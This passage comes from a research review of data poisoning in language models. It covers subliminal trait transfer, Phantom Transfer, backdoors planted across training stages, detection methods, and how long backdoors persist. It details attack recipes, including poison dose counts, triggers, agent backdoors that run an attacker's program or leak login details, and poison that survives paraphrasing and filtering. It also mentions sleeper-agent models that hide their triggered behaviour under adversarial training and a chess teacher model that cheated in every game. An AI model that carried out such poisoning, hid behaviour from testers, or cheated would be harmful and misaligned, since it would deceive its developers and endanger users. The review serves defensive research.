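The input can be about anything. As long as the two models' outputs on it differ, the student moves at least partly towards the teacher, including its trait. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with a different starting point, because its derivatives are different and $d$ no longer describes how it differs from the teacher. This matches the experiments, in which Cloud and colleagues could not pass the owl preference from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

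The proof relies on a change to the teacher's parameters, which a system prompt doesn't make. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) covers teachers that are only prompted. When a model given a prompt $s$ predicts data written under a prompt $s^*$, its expected loss is a constant plus the divergence between its predictions under the two prompts, so the loss is lowest when $s=s^*$. In principle, the prompt can be identified from the numbers it produced, although a human reader would see no sign of it.

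The link between the trait and the numbers does not seem to depend on meaning, as it would if a cat-loving model wrote more nines because people say cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested this by adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, which should mask such associations. Instead, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. The signal probably relies on accidental features of a network that only its copies share.

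### How robust and how general the effect is

The results of the number experiments depend on details of training. Most of the experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually disappeared when the system prompt changed. One student model named wolves 97.9% of the time under the prompt used in its training and 0.9% of the time under another.

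These failures do not show that the channel is safe. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, transferred a trait with full fine-tuning, though in most runs it faded later in training. Hu and colleagues added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt and transferred a trait to Llama models that had seemed immune. A developer could open or close the channel with a choice made for some other reason.

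Most of the traits researchers test are simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, chosen because they are easy to measure. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex traits in *Beyond Owls*. One teacher had learned to count letters, and training a student on its answers to unrelated instructions raised the student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another teacher cheated in every game of a chess task. Students trained on numbers it generated cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that did not cheat.

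In the chess experiment, the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which carry more information than text alone. A company that distils its own model has these probabilities, but one that downloads a dataset usually doesn't. In another test, a student learned part of an arbitrary mathematical function from the probabilities, but only the answer format from the text.

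A trait can also pass through a judge's scores, but the evidence so far suggests a much weaker effect. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write invented syllables or numbers, and a judge model with a favourite animal scored them. They detected transfer in 17 of the 46 valid set-ups at a 5% false-discovery rate. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, and in several cases the student's answers barely changed. Judges from another model family had no detectable effect. Judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers did change what students said, so the small effects for animals are not an upper limit.

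### Phantom Transfer and different base models

Draganov, Dur and colleagues showed in *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026) that hidden traits can pass between different models, so a developer cannot always protect itself by using a different model to write its training data. Their training data were short answers to everyday instructions, with every detectable reference to the target removed. In the set written to favour the United Kingdom, for example, one answer explains an API as "A software intermediary."

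The other targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan and Stalin. Data from Gemma 3 or GPT-4.1 made student models from several families name the target as their favourite in nearly every combination tested. After training on Gemma's data about Reagan, Qwen3-14B named him in 96% of answers and Llama 3.1 8B in 74%, but the newer Gemma 4 12B did so in only 6%. Students trained on clean data scored zero. GPT-4.1 failed to write an effective pro-Stalin dataset, possibly because its safety training interfered.

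Draganov and colleagues then applied 11 defences to the datasets, including a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after training on Gemma's data, for four of these defences.

| Target | Random removal | Judge told about the attack | Every answer paraphrased | Classifier trained on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
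| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

The judge model knew the target and how the attack worked but flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The classifier was trained on real poisoned examples for all four targets, which no ordinary defender would have, but it stopped only the attack in favour of Stalin. No defence worked for every target. Paraphrasing did cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24%, so Draganov and colleagues understate its effect when they call the gains from the strongest defences marginal.

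These results narrow the shared-base condition but don't refute it. Lists of numbers probably carry a trait through quirks specific to one network. Draganov and colleagues suggest that natural language offers another route, because models trained on similar web text learn similar associations between wording and subjects, but they have not identified the features responsible. The effects of rewriting the data fit this explanation. Cloud and colleagues lost the signal when they shuffled the numbers, whereas Phantom Transfer often survived paraphrasing by another model. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) likewise found that traits can pass through faithful paraphrases, even when the text's content contradicts the trait.

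*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that a hidden trait transfers much more weakly between different models than between models that share a base. Using another company's model to write training data therefore lowers the risk of transfer but does not remove it.

A model can also influence training by selecting existing data. Hu and colleagues prompted a small OLMo model to favour sycophancy or misalignment, then had it select 25,000 of the 740,000 pairs in an existing preference dataset. DPO on the selected pairs made all five student models more sycophantic or misaligned, including four unrelated to the model that chose the pairs. A model that filters training data may therefore need the same protection as one that writes it.

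### Social bias in neutral stories and code

*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) extended this work to traits with clearer social consequences. Misaligned teacher models wrote stories and code under prompts that expressed a stereotype, such as that Muslims are dangerous. Filters removed every example that mentioned the group, even indirectly. Student models then trained on the remaining examples.

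The test asks questions that its short scenarios do not settle, such as which of two people committed a crime, so the right answer is always that nobody can tell. Its score is

$$\text{bias} = 100\,\beta\,(1-\text{accuracy}),$$

where $\beta$ measures how far the answers lean towards the stereotype. The table shows the average rise over four stereotypes when each student learned from a teacher of its own model family.

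| Student | After stories | After code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +25.2 | +15.8 |
| Mistral 7B | +19.5 | +2.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +16.4 | +5.5 |

These averages use the highest score each student reached during training, so they overstate the typical effect. The score would also rise if a biased model only became worse at recognising unclear questions. However, the rise was mostly specific to the chosen group. In one comparison, bias against Muslims rose by 31.7 points in the Llama student while the average for other religious groups fell by 3.0.

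Mathematical solutions transmitted almost nothing; the largest rise was 2.5 points. The teacher has far more choices of wording in a story than in a solution with one right answer, and code falls in between. A developer could reasonably put more effort into checking a model that writes conversations than one that writes only arithmetic, though Cloud and colleagues' misalignment result shows that mathematics is not always safe.

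The teachers that wrote the training stories were misaligned and had biased prompts, and both the misalignment and the prompts contributed to the rise in bias scores. Stories from an ordinary teacher with the same prompts lowered the scores, and stories from a misaligned teacher without those prompts raised them by only 4.7 points. Scores also rose more when the teacher came from the same model family as the model being trained. Averaged over the four stereotypes, Mistral's score rose by 19.3 points after training on stories from a Mistral teacher and by 6.6 with a Llama teacher. OLMo's score rose by 13.5 points with an OLMo teacher and fell by 2.7 with a Llama teacher.

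The team also tried to implant the opposites of three stereotypes, for example that poor people are diligent. In free-form answers, implanting the stereotypes raised the share of biased responses by 26 to 62 percentage points, while implanting their opposites had effects of only 2 to 5 points. The hidden signal seems to work best when it strengthens something the student model already learned in pretraining.

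Cho et al. and Draganov et al. tested their student models after SFT alone. They found larger shifts than many of those in earlier sections, but did not measure whether the shifts persist through preference training or reinforcement learning.

### When clean data weaken or strengthen a trait

The obvious precaution is to mix one teacher's data with data from others, but experiments disagree about whether this helps. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) found that transfer nearly stopped when an unbiased teacher supplied 25% of the data. Hu and colleagues also found that the student's preference weakened as they replaced more of the 10,000 lists in their dataset with unbiased ones.

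Clarke and colleagues found the opposite in November 2026. Their teacher model wrote number lists under an instruction to answer only in German, and each request came from a user called Michael. A student trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users to the training data. The new student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not. Extra training on the 5,000 biased lists did not produce this behavior, so adding the clean lists caused it.

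Schrodi and colleagues wanted their student to acquire a general preference, and nothing marked which lists came from the biased teacher, so clean lists contradicted the biased ones. In Clarke and colleagues' data, the name marks every biased list, so clean lists show the student when the trait applies. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

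The two studies also varied the proportion of biased examples differently. Hu and colleagues replaced biased examples with clean ones, while Clarke and colleagues' main test kept the biased examples and added clean ones. This difference matters less than the marker, because the German trait also appeared when the total number of examples was fixed. With 30,000 lists in total, the rate of German answers was 58.7% when 30% of the lists were biased, and zero when all or none were.

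Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Let $n_p$ be the number of biased examples and $n_c$ the number of clean ones, and let $q$ measure how closely the clean task matches the biased one, from 0 to 1. The share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}.$$

The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Biased lists alone fit a link between German and either the name Michael or the task of continuing numbers. Training favors the link to the task because it takes a smaller change to the model, and the trait then doesn't appear in ordinary conversations, which contain no number lists. Adding clean lists rules out that link and leaves the one to the name. With the team's illustrative values of $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 biased lists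 give $L=0.03$ alone and $L=0.76$ with 100,000 matching clean lists. If the clean data are unrelated, $q=0$ and $L$ stays at 0.03. Consistent with this, the German answers disappeared when the team replaced all the clean lists with general instructions.

When the attack in Phantom Transfer has no trigger, clean data dilutes it in the ordinary way. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, so the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. Clean data can therefore protect against a broad change in values, even though it can also help create a backdoor.

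Such a marker could arise by accident. If one data-writing model always uses a certain template or covers only one subject, the student may show that model's trait only when that template or subject comes up. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing templates and tags that identify the source, but have not tested this. They used two small language models and almost always trained them with LoRA, so the effect may differ in a full pipeline. There is also some evidence that mixing teachers helps. Chauhan and Shah (2026) found in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* that the signals from several teachers cancelled out in small networks that classify digits.

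### Detecting a hidden trait

Cloud and colleagues tried to identify the trait by showing the data to other language models, but this failed. Later methods look for statistical traces and differ in how much the developer has to know beforehand.

Cho and colleagues start with a suspected bias. They write it as a system prompt $s_b$ and ask how much more likely the prompt makes each response $r$ to its request $p$:

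$$w=\log P(r\mid p,s_b)-\log P(r\mid p).$$

The test flags a dataset if its average $w$ is more than three standard deviations above the average for 20 harmless prompts with the same sentence structure. It flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It caught all six datasets about religion but only one of six about gender. It can only detect biases that somebody thinks to test for.

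Hu and colleagues search for the prompt instead. They adjust a string of artificial tokens until it helps the model predict the dataset, ask the model to put that string into words, and keep the sentences that predict the data best. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered prompt named the teacher's animal. The method sometimes worked even on data that had not changed the student, so it could reveal a trait that only a different training set-up would bring out. The method was much less reliable when the researchers had biased the teacher by altering its internal activity rather than its prompt.

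In October 2026, Egan and colleagues published a method that needs no guess about the trait. It fine-tunes the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher. If $\Delta_j$ is the change in parameters from dataset $j$, $\bar\Delta$ their average and $S$ their covariance across datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

$$\hat u \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta.$$

Dividing by the variation favours effects that are similar across all the datasets. Suppose a skill has an average effect of 5 with a variance of 5, and a trait has an average effect of 1 with a variance of 0.01. If the two vary independently, the skill gets a weight of 1 and the trait a weight of 100, although the skill's average effect is larger. In the tests, removing the estimated direction eliminated the animal preferences with little or no loss of performance on the tasks. Amplifying it made the model mention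 the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a developer could see what the trait was.

The method returns a direction whether or not a trait exists, so a person still has to interpret it. Egan and colleagues tested it only on animal preferences, in one Qwen model fine-tuned with LoRA, and the teacher had the same system prompt for every dataset. The method could miss a trait that appears in only some of the datasets.

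Two of these three methods depend on knowing where the data came from. Egan and colleagues' method requires several datasets from the same teacher. Cho and colleagues have each model score its own data, because a model from another family produces false alarms.

A developer that records which model wrote its training data can also test that teacher model, where a trait is usually stronger than in its students. The chess teacher cheated in every game, while its students cheated in little more than half. If a teacher fails a test, the developer can withdraw everything it wrote, including the thousands of examples that look harmless. This is easiest when a company trains a model on the outputs of its own earlier model, as OpenAI has done, because it still has the earlier model. If a public dataset doesn't record which models wrote it, the developer may have no teacher to test. For this part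 of the pipeline, knowing which model wrote the data is therefore better protection than reading the data.

Such records identify the teacher model that wrote the data but don't show whether it has a hidden trait, so developers also need to test both the teacher and the student trained on its data. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so a test for one known trait is too narrow. When Draganov and colleagues asked finished models about their loyalties and preferences, a judge noticed something odd in every evaluation of the standard attack, compared with 30% for a clean model. The same questions were much less effective at exposing models that showed the preference only after a trigger.

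## Backdoor experiments in one stage and in several

Backdoors are the easiest kind of poisoning to score, because a model either does what the attacker wanted or does not. Researchers have therefore planted them in nearly every stage of training. The results are the closest available to a direct comparison of the pipeline's parts, and they also show how much of a planted behaviour survives later stages.

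### A near-constant number of documents in pretraining

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on text with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it. These documents taught the models to write gibberish after a certain phrase. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the smallest got 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. The team trained every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

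The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. Perplexity after the trigger rose by more than 200, and a rise of 50 is enough to make text noticeably worse. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no clear difference to the attack's success.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. As a share of the largest corpus, that is

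$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.00016\%.$$

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the corpus of the smallest model, which had 600 million parameters. Poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model therefore took the same number of documents but only about 1/22 as large a share of the corpus. If the attack had needed 0.0035% of the larger model's corpus too, it would have required about 5,400 documents.

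Clean text probably does so little because it never contains the trigger, so it doesn't teach the model to write anything different after that phrase. Still, further clean pretraining slowly weakened a different backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. That backdoor made the model switch from English to German.

The Pythia model learned this backdoor equally well a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and near the end. It took about 4,100 poisoned passages, so the figure of 250 doesn't hold in every case. These passages filled four whole batches, though, and the team found that models need more poisoned examples when the examples are packed closely together.

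Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, some of which contained the German backdoor. Success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whatever the total. The researchers fitted a curve to these results:

$$\text{ASR}\approx\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{c^{k}}.$$

ASR is the attack success rate, $n$ is the total number of examples, $k$ is the number of poisoned ones, and $c$ is a constant of about 0.9. Solving for $k$ at 80% success gives

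$$k=\frac{\ln\big[\ln(n/2)/\ln(1/0.8)\big]}{\ln(1/c)}.$$

Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises $k$ by only about a sixth, whatever the value of $c$. Other curves might fit equally well, so the exact form means little. The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

As in the toy example at the start, which stage looks more sensitive depends on whether we count poisoned items or measure their share of the data. Fine-tuning looks more sensitive by count, since it took at most 90 examples compared with 250 documents for pretraining. Pretraining looks more sensitive by share, since 90 of 100,000 fine-tuning examples is 0.09%, more than 500 times the share in pretraining. The planted behaviours differed, so neither ratio is precise.

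### Backdoors that reach a working agent

Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) followed a backdoor from pretraining to a finished agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. The researchers pretrained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then post-trained them on clean data with SFT, DPO and GRPO. The backdoor still made the agent run a program from the attacker's server.

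The experiments used two kinds of trigger. One was an ordinary file path that could appear in a user's own request, and the other was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The table shows success after all three stages of post-training, averaged over three runs.

| Parameters | Ordinary path, at least once in 32 tries | Ordinary path, per try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, per try |
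|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The paper emphasises the rates for 32 tries, because an attacker may get many chances and need only one success. For a single request, the largest model's rate is about half as high. Successes also clustered on certain prompts. If every try with the rare string had an independent 1.8% chance, about 44% of prompts would have produced a success within 32 tries, but only 10.5% did. Results also varied widely between runs, from 24% to 84% for the middle-sized model with the ordinary path.

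Post-training did almost nothing to remove this backdoor. With the ordinary path, the largest model's 32-try rate was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the harmful command in at most 0.06% of samples. They also scored as well as clean models on capability tests, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

The poison was much more effective when the documents described the planted rule in ordinary prose, as in the results above, than when they contained sample conversations showing the behaviour. With sample conversations, the largest model's rate with the ordinary path was only 3.2%. The researchers suggest that clean post-training easily overwrites a pattern of response but does not correct a belief. Filters that look for copied chat transcripts would therefore miss the more effective kind of poison.

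With a much smaller dose of 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts within 32 tries. Souly and colleagues needed slightly less poison than this to produce gibberish reliably, so a more complex behaviour that has to survive post-training seems to need far more. This was a single run, and a dose 20 times as large gave only 0.8%, so both figures are uncertain.

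### Poison in a single later stage

Attacks on SFT data need few examples. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) found that about 100 poisoned examples could make a model misjudge text containing a trigger phrase without affecting its accuracy on ordinary text.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied poisoned datasets that also raise a model's score on a public benchmark, which gives developers a reason to use them. The researchers poisoned between 2% and 10% of the data in 30 combinations of task, model and attack. The attack success rate ranged from 82% to 100%, and the benchmark score improved every time. The success rate was still at least 90% after another model rewrote the poisoned examples and a filter removed those too similar to the benchmark. Generating new data from a suspect source may therefore carry over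 the backdoor.

Preference data was harder to poison in the first major study of it, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagined a dishonest labeller who adds a trigger to some prompts and marks the more harmful response as better. They trained reward models on this data, then used PPO to train Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The reward model was easy to corrupt. When 0.5% of the pairs (212) were poisoned, the smaller reward model scored the safe response higher only 42.5% of the time with the trigger present. Without the trigger, its accuracy was still 74.5%, slightly better than that of a clean reward model. But the finished language model showed the backdoor only when about 5% of the pairs (roughly 2,100) were poisoned.

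The gap arises because a wrong reward has little effect on answers that the language model almost never gives. This study used the same prompts for the reward model and PPO, so a higher poisoning rate also gave the language model more prompts containing the trigger, and therefore more chances to give a harmful answer and be rewarded for it.

A poisoning rate of 3% was enough when PPO went through the data twice, or when the attacker targeted only one topic. Two passes at 3% worked less well than one pass at 5%, even though the model saw more poisoned prompts in total. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts, unlike in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But the second pass repeated the same prompts instead of adding new ones, so this is a fairly weak test of whether rate or number matters more.

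Later work found DPO easier to poison, as one would expect from a method that trains directly on the labels. Sanderson and colleagues needed to poison only 2% of the preference pairs for complete success with DPO. Preference backdoors may also be less precise than attackers intend. According to the summary of the PoisonBench benchmark in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025), models often responded to variations of the trigger that were not in their training data. Such a backdoor is harder to find by searching for one fixed phrase, but also more likely to be activated by accident.

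### Poison in two stages at once

In June 2026, Sanderson and colleagues tested combinations of stages on Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Qwen 3. They planted a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests when a certain phrase appears. When they poisoned 2% of the refusal examples in SFT (90 examples), the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time right after SFT. Clean DPO or clean PPO then brought the success rate close to zero in every model.

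The next table shows what happened in the smallest Qwen model when the team varied the amount of poison in SFT and DPO. The numbers of items are estimates that assume the team used all of a public preference set, which has about 42,500 pairs by Rando and Tramèr's counts.

| Refusal examples poisoned in SFT | Preference pairs poisoned in DPO | Poisoned items, roughly | Success after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
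| 4% | 0% | 180 | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 640 | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 850 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 450 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 300 | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues treat corrupting 0.5% of one dataset and 1% of the other as the same budget as corrupting 1.5% of the preference pairs. But the preference set is far larger than the set of refusals, so the split attack used about 30% fewer items and still did better. For the same reason, the attack in the last row, which did worse, was smaller, not larger as the paper presents it.

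With PPO, neither stage was enough by itself. Poisoning the reward model after clean SFT had almost no success, even with 5% of the pairs poisoned. Adding the 2% SFT poison made the attack succeed in every model except the smallest Qwen, where it failed even with 10% of the pairs poisoned. The paper labels its grid of PPO success rates as coming from this Qwen model, which must be a mistake, but separate results for Llama also show that the attack needs both stages.

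The formula given earlier for the optimal PPO model shows how two harmless-looking faults can combine. The odds of a response are its odds under the SFT model multiplied by $\exp(\delta/\beta)$, where $\delta$ is its advantage in reward. Sanderson and colleagues used $\beta=0.3$. Suppose that a clean reward model scores a harmful answer 2 points below a refusal and a poisoned one scores it 2 points above. The multiplier is then about 1/786 with the clean reward model and 786 with the poisoned one. These reward scores and the other figures below are invented.

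| SFT data | Reward model | Harmful answers to the trigger after SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | Clean | 90% | 1.1% |
| Clean | Poisoned | 0.001% | 0.8% |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | 90% | 99.99% |

As in the earlier example of removing stages, testing one stage at a time understates the danger. Each fault alone gives a rate of about 1%, but together they give the attacker almost complete control. SFT makes the harmful answer common enough to appear during PPO, and the poisoned reward model keeps PPO from removing it.

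This may also explain why Rando and Tramèr succeeded with 5% of the pairs while Sanderson and colleagues failed. For simplicity, Rando and Tramèr also used the poisoned data for SFT. They state that the attack works after clean SFT too, but the later results give some reason to doubt that this holds in general.

An attacker may be able to poison two stages with the same trigger by corrupting one dataset. Developers often take SFT examples from the preferred responses in a preference dataset, then use the same dataset for DPO or a reward model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* and *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) both built their clean post-training partly this way.

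Two attackers who don't coordinate are less of a problem. When Sanderson and colleagues planted different triggers in SFT and DPO, the DPO trigger had a strong effect on Llama and the SFT trigger had a weak one. Both triggers together had about the same effect as the DPO trigger alone. With PPO, neither trigger had much effect.

### Why some backdoors survive clean training

The best-known evidence that backdoors persist is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), by Hubinger and other Anthropic researchers. They trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, then tried to remove the behaviour. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their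 triggers better and so hide the behaviour.

Later that year, Zhang and colleagues tested whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive post-training. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining tokens of models with up to 7 billion parameters, then applied clean SFT and DPO. Backdoors that made the models produce gibberish or reveal the user's prompt survived. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts and clearly survived even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. But a backdoor meant to make the models comply with harmful requests had no measurable effect on safety after post-training.

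What the clean data contain explains much of this pattern. Let $L_b$ be the model's loss on the backdoor, which is low when the backdoor is strong. Let $g_b$ be the gradient of that loss and $g_c$ the gradient of the loss on clean data. After one clean training step of size $\eta$,

$$L_b(\theta-\eta g_c)\approx L_b(\theta)-\eta\,g_b^{\top}g_c.$$

If the clean data oppose the planted behaviour, $g_b^{\top}g_c$ is negative, so the loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If the data are unrelated to it, the product is close to zero and the backdoor stays. Safety training directly opposes compliance with harmful requests, the behaviour that faded in the experiments of both Zhang and colleagues and Sanderson and colleagues. But it rarely covers gibberish or which program to run when a file path appears.

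Souly and colleagues' smaller tests are consistent with this. They took GPT-3.5 Turbo models with the German backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, although none contained the trigger. Similar training cut the rate almost to zero in Pythia.

The amount of clean training also matters. The DPO stage that left the agent backdoor intact had about 220 training steps, while Sanderson and colleagues' DPO would have had about 2,700, with a learning rate five times as high. The two studies may therefore seem to conflict partly because one DPO stage changed the model more than the other. Even unrelated data can remove a backdoor if there is enough of it. In one of Souly and colleagues' tests on Llama, 100,000 harmless examples reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero.

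Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that a backdoor's initial strength also matters. They studied the case of a company that builds a programming agent from someone else's model without knowing that the model has a backdoor. The backdoor makes the agent send out confidential login details, and it initially worked every time. Clean SFT on programming tasks reduced its success rate to 8% in a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in one with 7 billion and 7% in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning then changed these rates by at most one percentage point.

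Stronger backdoors survived SFT better, and so did those whose gradients conflicted less with the clean data. When the attacker prepared the 7-billion-parameter model with later training in mind, the attack succeeded 74% of the time after SFT and 76% after reinforcement learning. The attacker never saw the company's data. A starting model from another developer therefore needs as much protection as any dataset, and clean post-training is a poor substitute for knowing where the model came from.

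The persistence of the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* fits this explanation fairly well. Zhang and colleagues point out that *Sleeper Agents* planted them by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, which probably made them strong. Souly and colleagues add that the backdoors lasted longest in the largest models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. No one has varied all these factors in one experiment, so their relative importance is unknown.

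It is also unclear whether clean training deletes a backdoor or only suppresses it. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that preference training deactivates the backdoor rather than deletes it, because it reappeared when they poisoned the preference data. But in those runs the poisoned stage replaced the clean one, so the backdoor may never have gone away. Their three-stage runs are a better test. When clean DPO came between poisoned SFT and PPO with a poisoned reward model, the backdoor mostly did not return, which suggests that clean DPO had removed most of it. However, a backdoor planted during DPO survived into PPO.

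### Model size

Larger models are generally no safer from poisoning than smaller ones, and several studies found them easier to poison. In the 2023 study of instruction tuning, 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many errors in a model with 3 billion parameters as in one with 770 million. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that, on average, larger models learned harmful behaviour faster from poisoned fine-tuning data, although the Gemma 2 family probably showed the opposite trend.

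The agent experiments give clearer evidence for pretraining, because all three model sizes trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text. With both triggers, the attack succeeded more often in larger models. Souly and colleagues increased the clean text along with model size and found no difference between sizes, which would make sense if larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples offset any dilution of the poisoned text.

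Other results show no consistent trend with model size. Rando and Tramèr needed about the same poisoning rate for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models revealed their prompts more readily, but saw no clear effect of size on the other attacks. In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, a 30-billion-parameter model kept less of its backdoor than a 7-billion-parameter one, but the larger model uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time. None of these models is close in size to the largest commercial ones.

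### Attack success and changes in values

Attack success rates and shifts in values have no common unit, but a backdoor's effect on a model's average behaviour is easy to work out. Let $f$ be the share of all prompts that contain the trigger, $a$ the attack success rate and $a_0$ the rate of the same behaviour in a clean model. The change in average behaviour is then

$$f\,(a-a_0).$$

If a backdoor's trigger appears in one prompt in a million and works 93% of the time, it raises the behaviour's overall frequency by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. A survey of the model's opinions would not detect this increase, but the backdoor could still do serious damage when someone used it.

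The distinction is less clear when the trigger is common. Abbas and colleagues used a dialect as the trigger. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on ordinary instructions mixed with a few prompts in African American Vernacular English, each paired with an answer expressing a racist stereotype. When 1% of the data was poisoned, or about 40 examples in the smaller dataset, answers to prompts in this dialect became markedly more toxic, while answers to prompts in standard English changed little. The effect was stronger in the larger model.

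Nearly every message from people who write in that dialect contains the trigger, so the backdoor changes how the model responds to them in general. A test written only in standard English would miss this change. The toxicity scores came from an automatic classifier and might partly reflect the dialect itself, but GPT-4o also found more stereotypes in the answers. The team did not test whether the effect survives preference training.

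One backdoor in Wu and colleagues' study is also close to a change in values. It made models refuse harmless questions about preventing self-harm or reducing the dangers of drug use. The trigger was the subject itself, so anyone who asked for this kind of help could set it off.

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because one of their four attacks had no trigger. For that attack, they planted conversations that favoured one product over another or gave a wrong answer to a factual comparison, such as which of two rivers is longer. After SFT and DPO, the models still leaned consistently towards the planted answers when the questions were reworded. Only the product preferences resemble values. Graf and colleagues later found that most of a similar preference faded during SFT in their larger models.

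The small number of documents that can plant a backdoor is probably not enough to change a broad value. A backdoor's trigger rarely appears in clean text, while documents meant to change a broad value compete with all the other training text on the subject. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, the late documents about badly behaved AI had more effect than the early ones, but even they contained more than a thousand times as many tokens as the 250 documents that planted a reliable backdoor.

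## Theory and experiments on wrong labels and wrong rewards

The harm from wrong labels and rewards depends largely on where the errors fall. Random errors are equally likely on every item. Systematic errors favour the same kind of answer each time, as when a labeller always prefers the longer response. Exploitable errors are faults in a reward that the model can discover and use repeatedly, such as a test program that passes some wrong answers.

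Random errors mostly slow learning. Systematic errors change what the model learns about the subjects they affect, and exploitable errors can get worse as training continues. Most of the evidence comes from studies of accuracy in mathematics and programming, so applying it to values requires a further inference.

### What one flipped label does

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out the effect of a flipped label on DPO for a simple class of models, called log-linear. A fixed list of numbers, $\psi(x,y)$, describes each prompt $x$ with its response $y$, and training adjusts only the weights $\theta$ on those numbers:

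$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\exp\big(\theta^{\top}\psi(x,y)\big).$$

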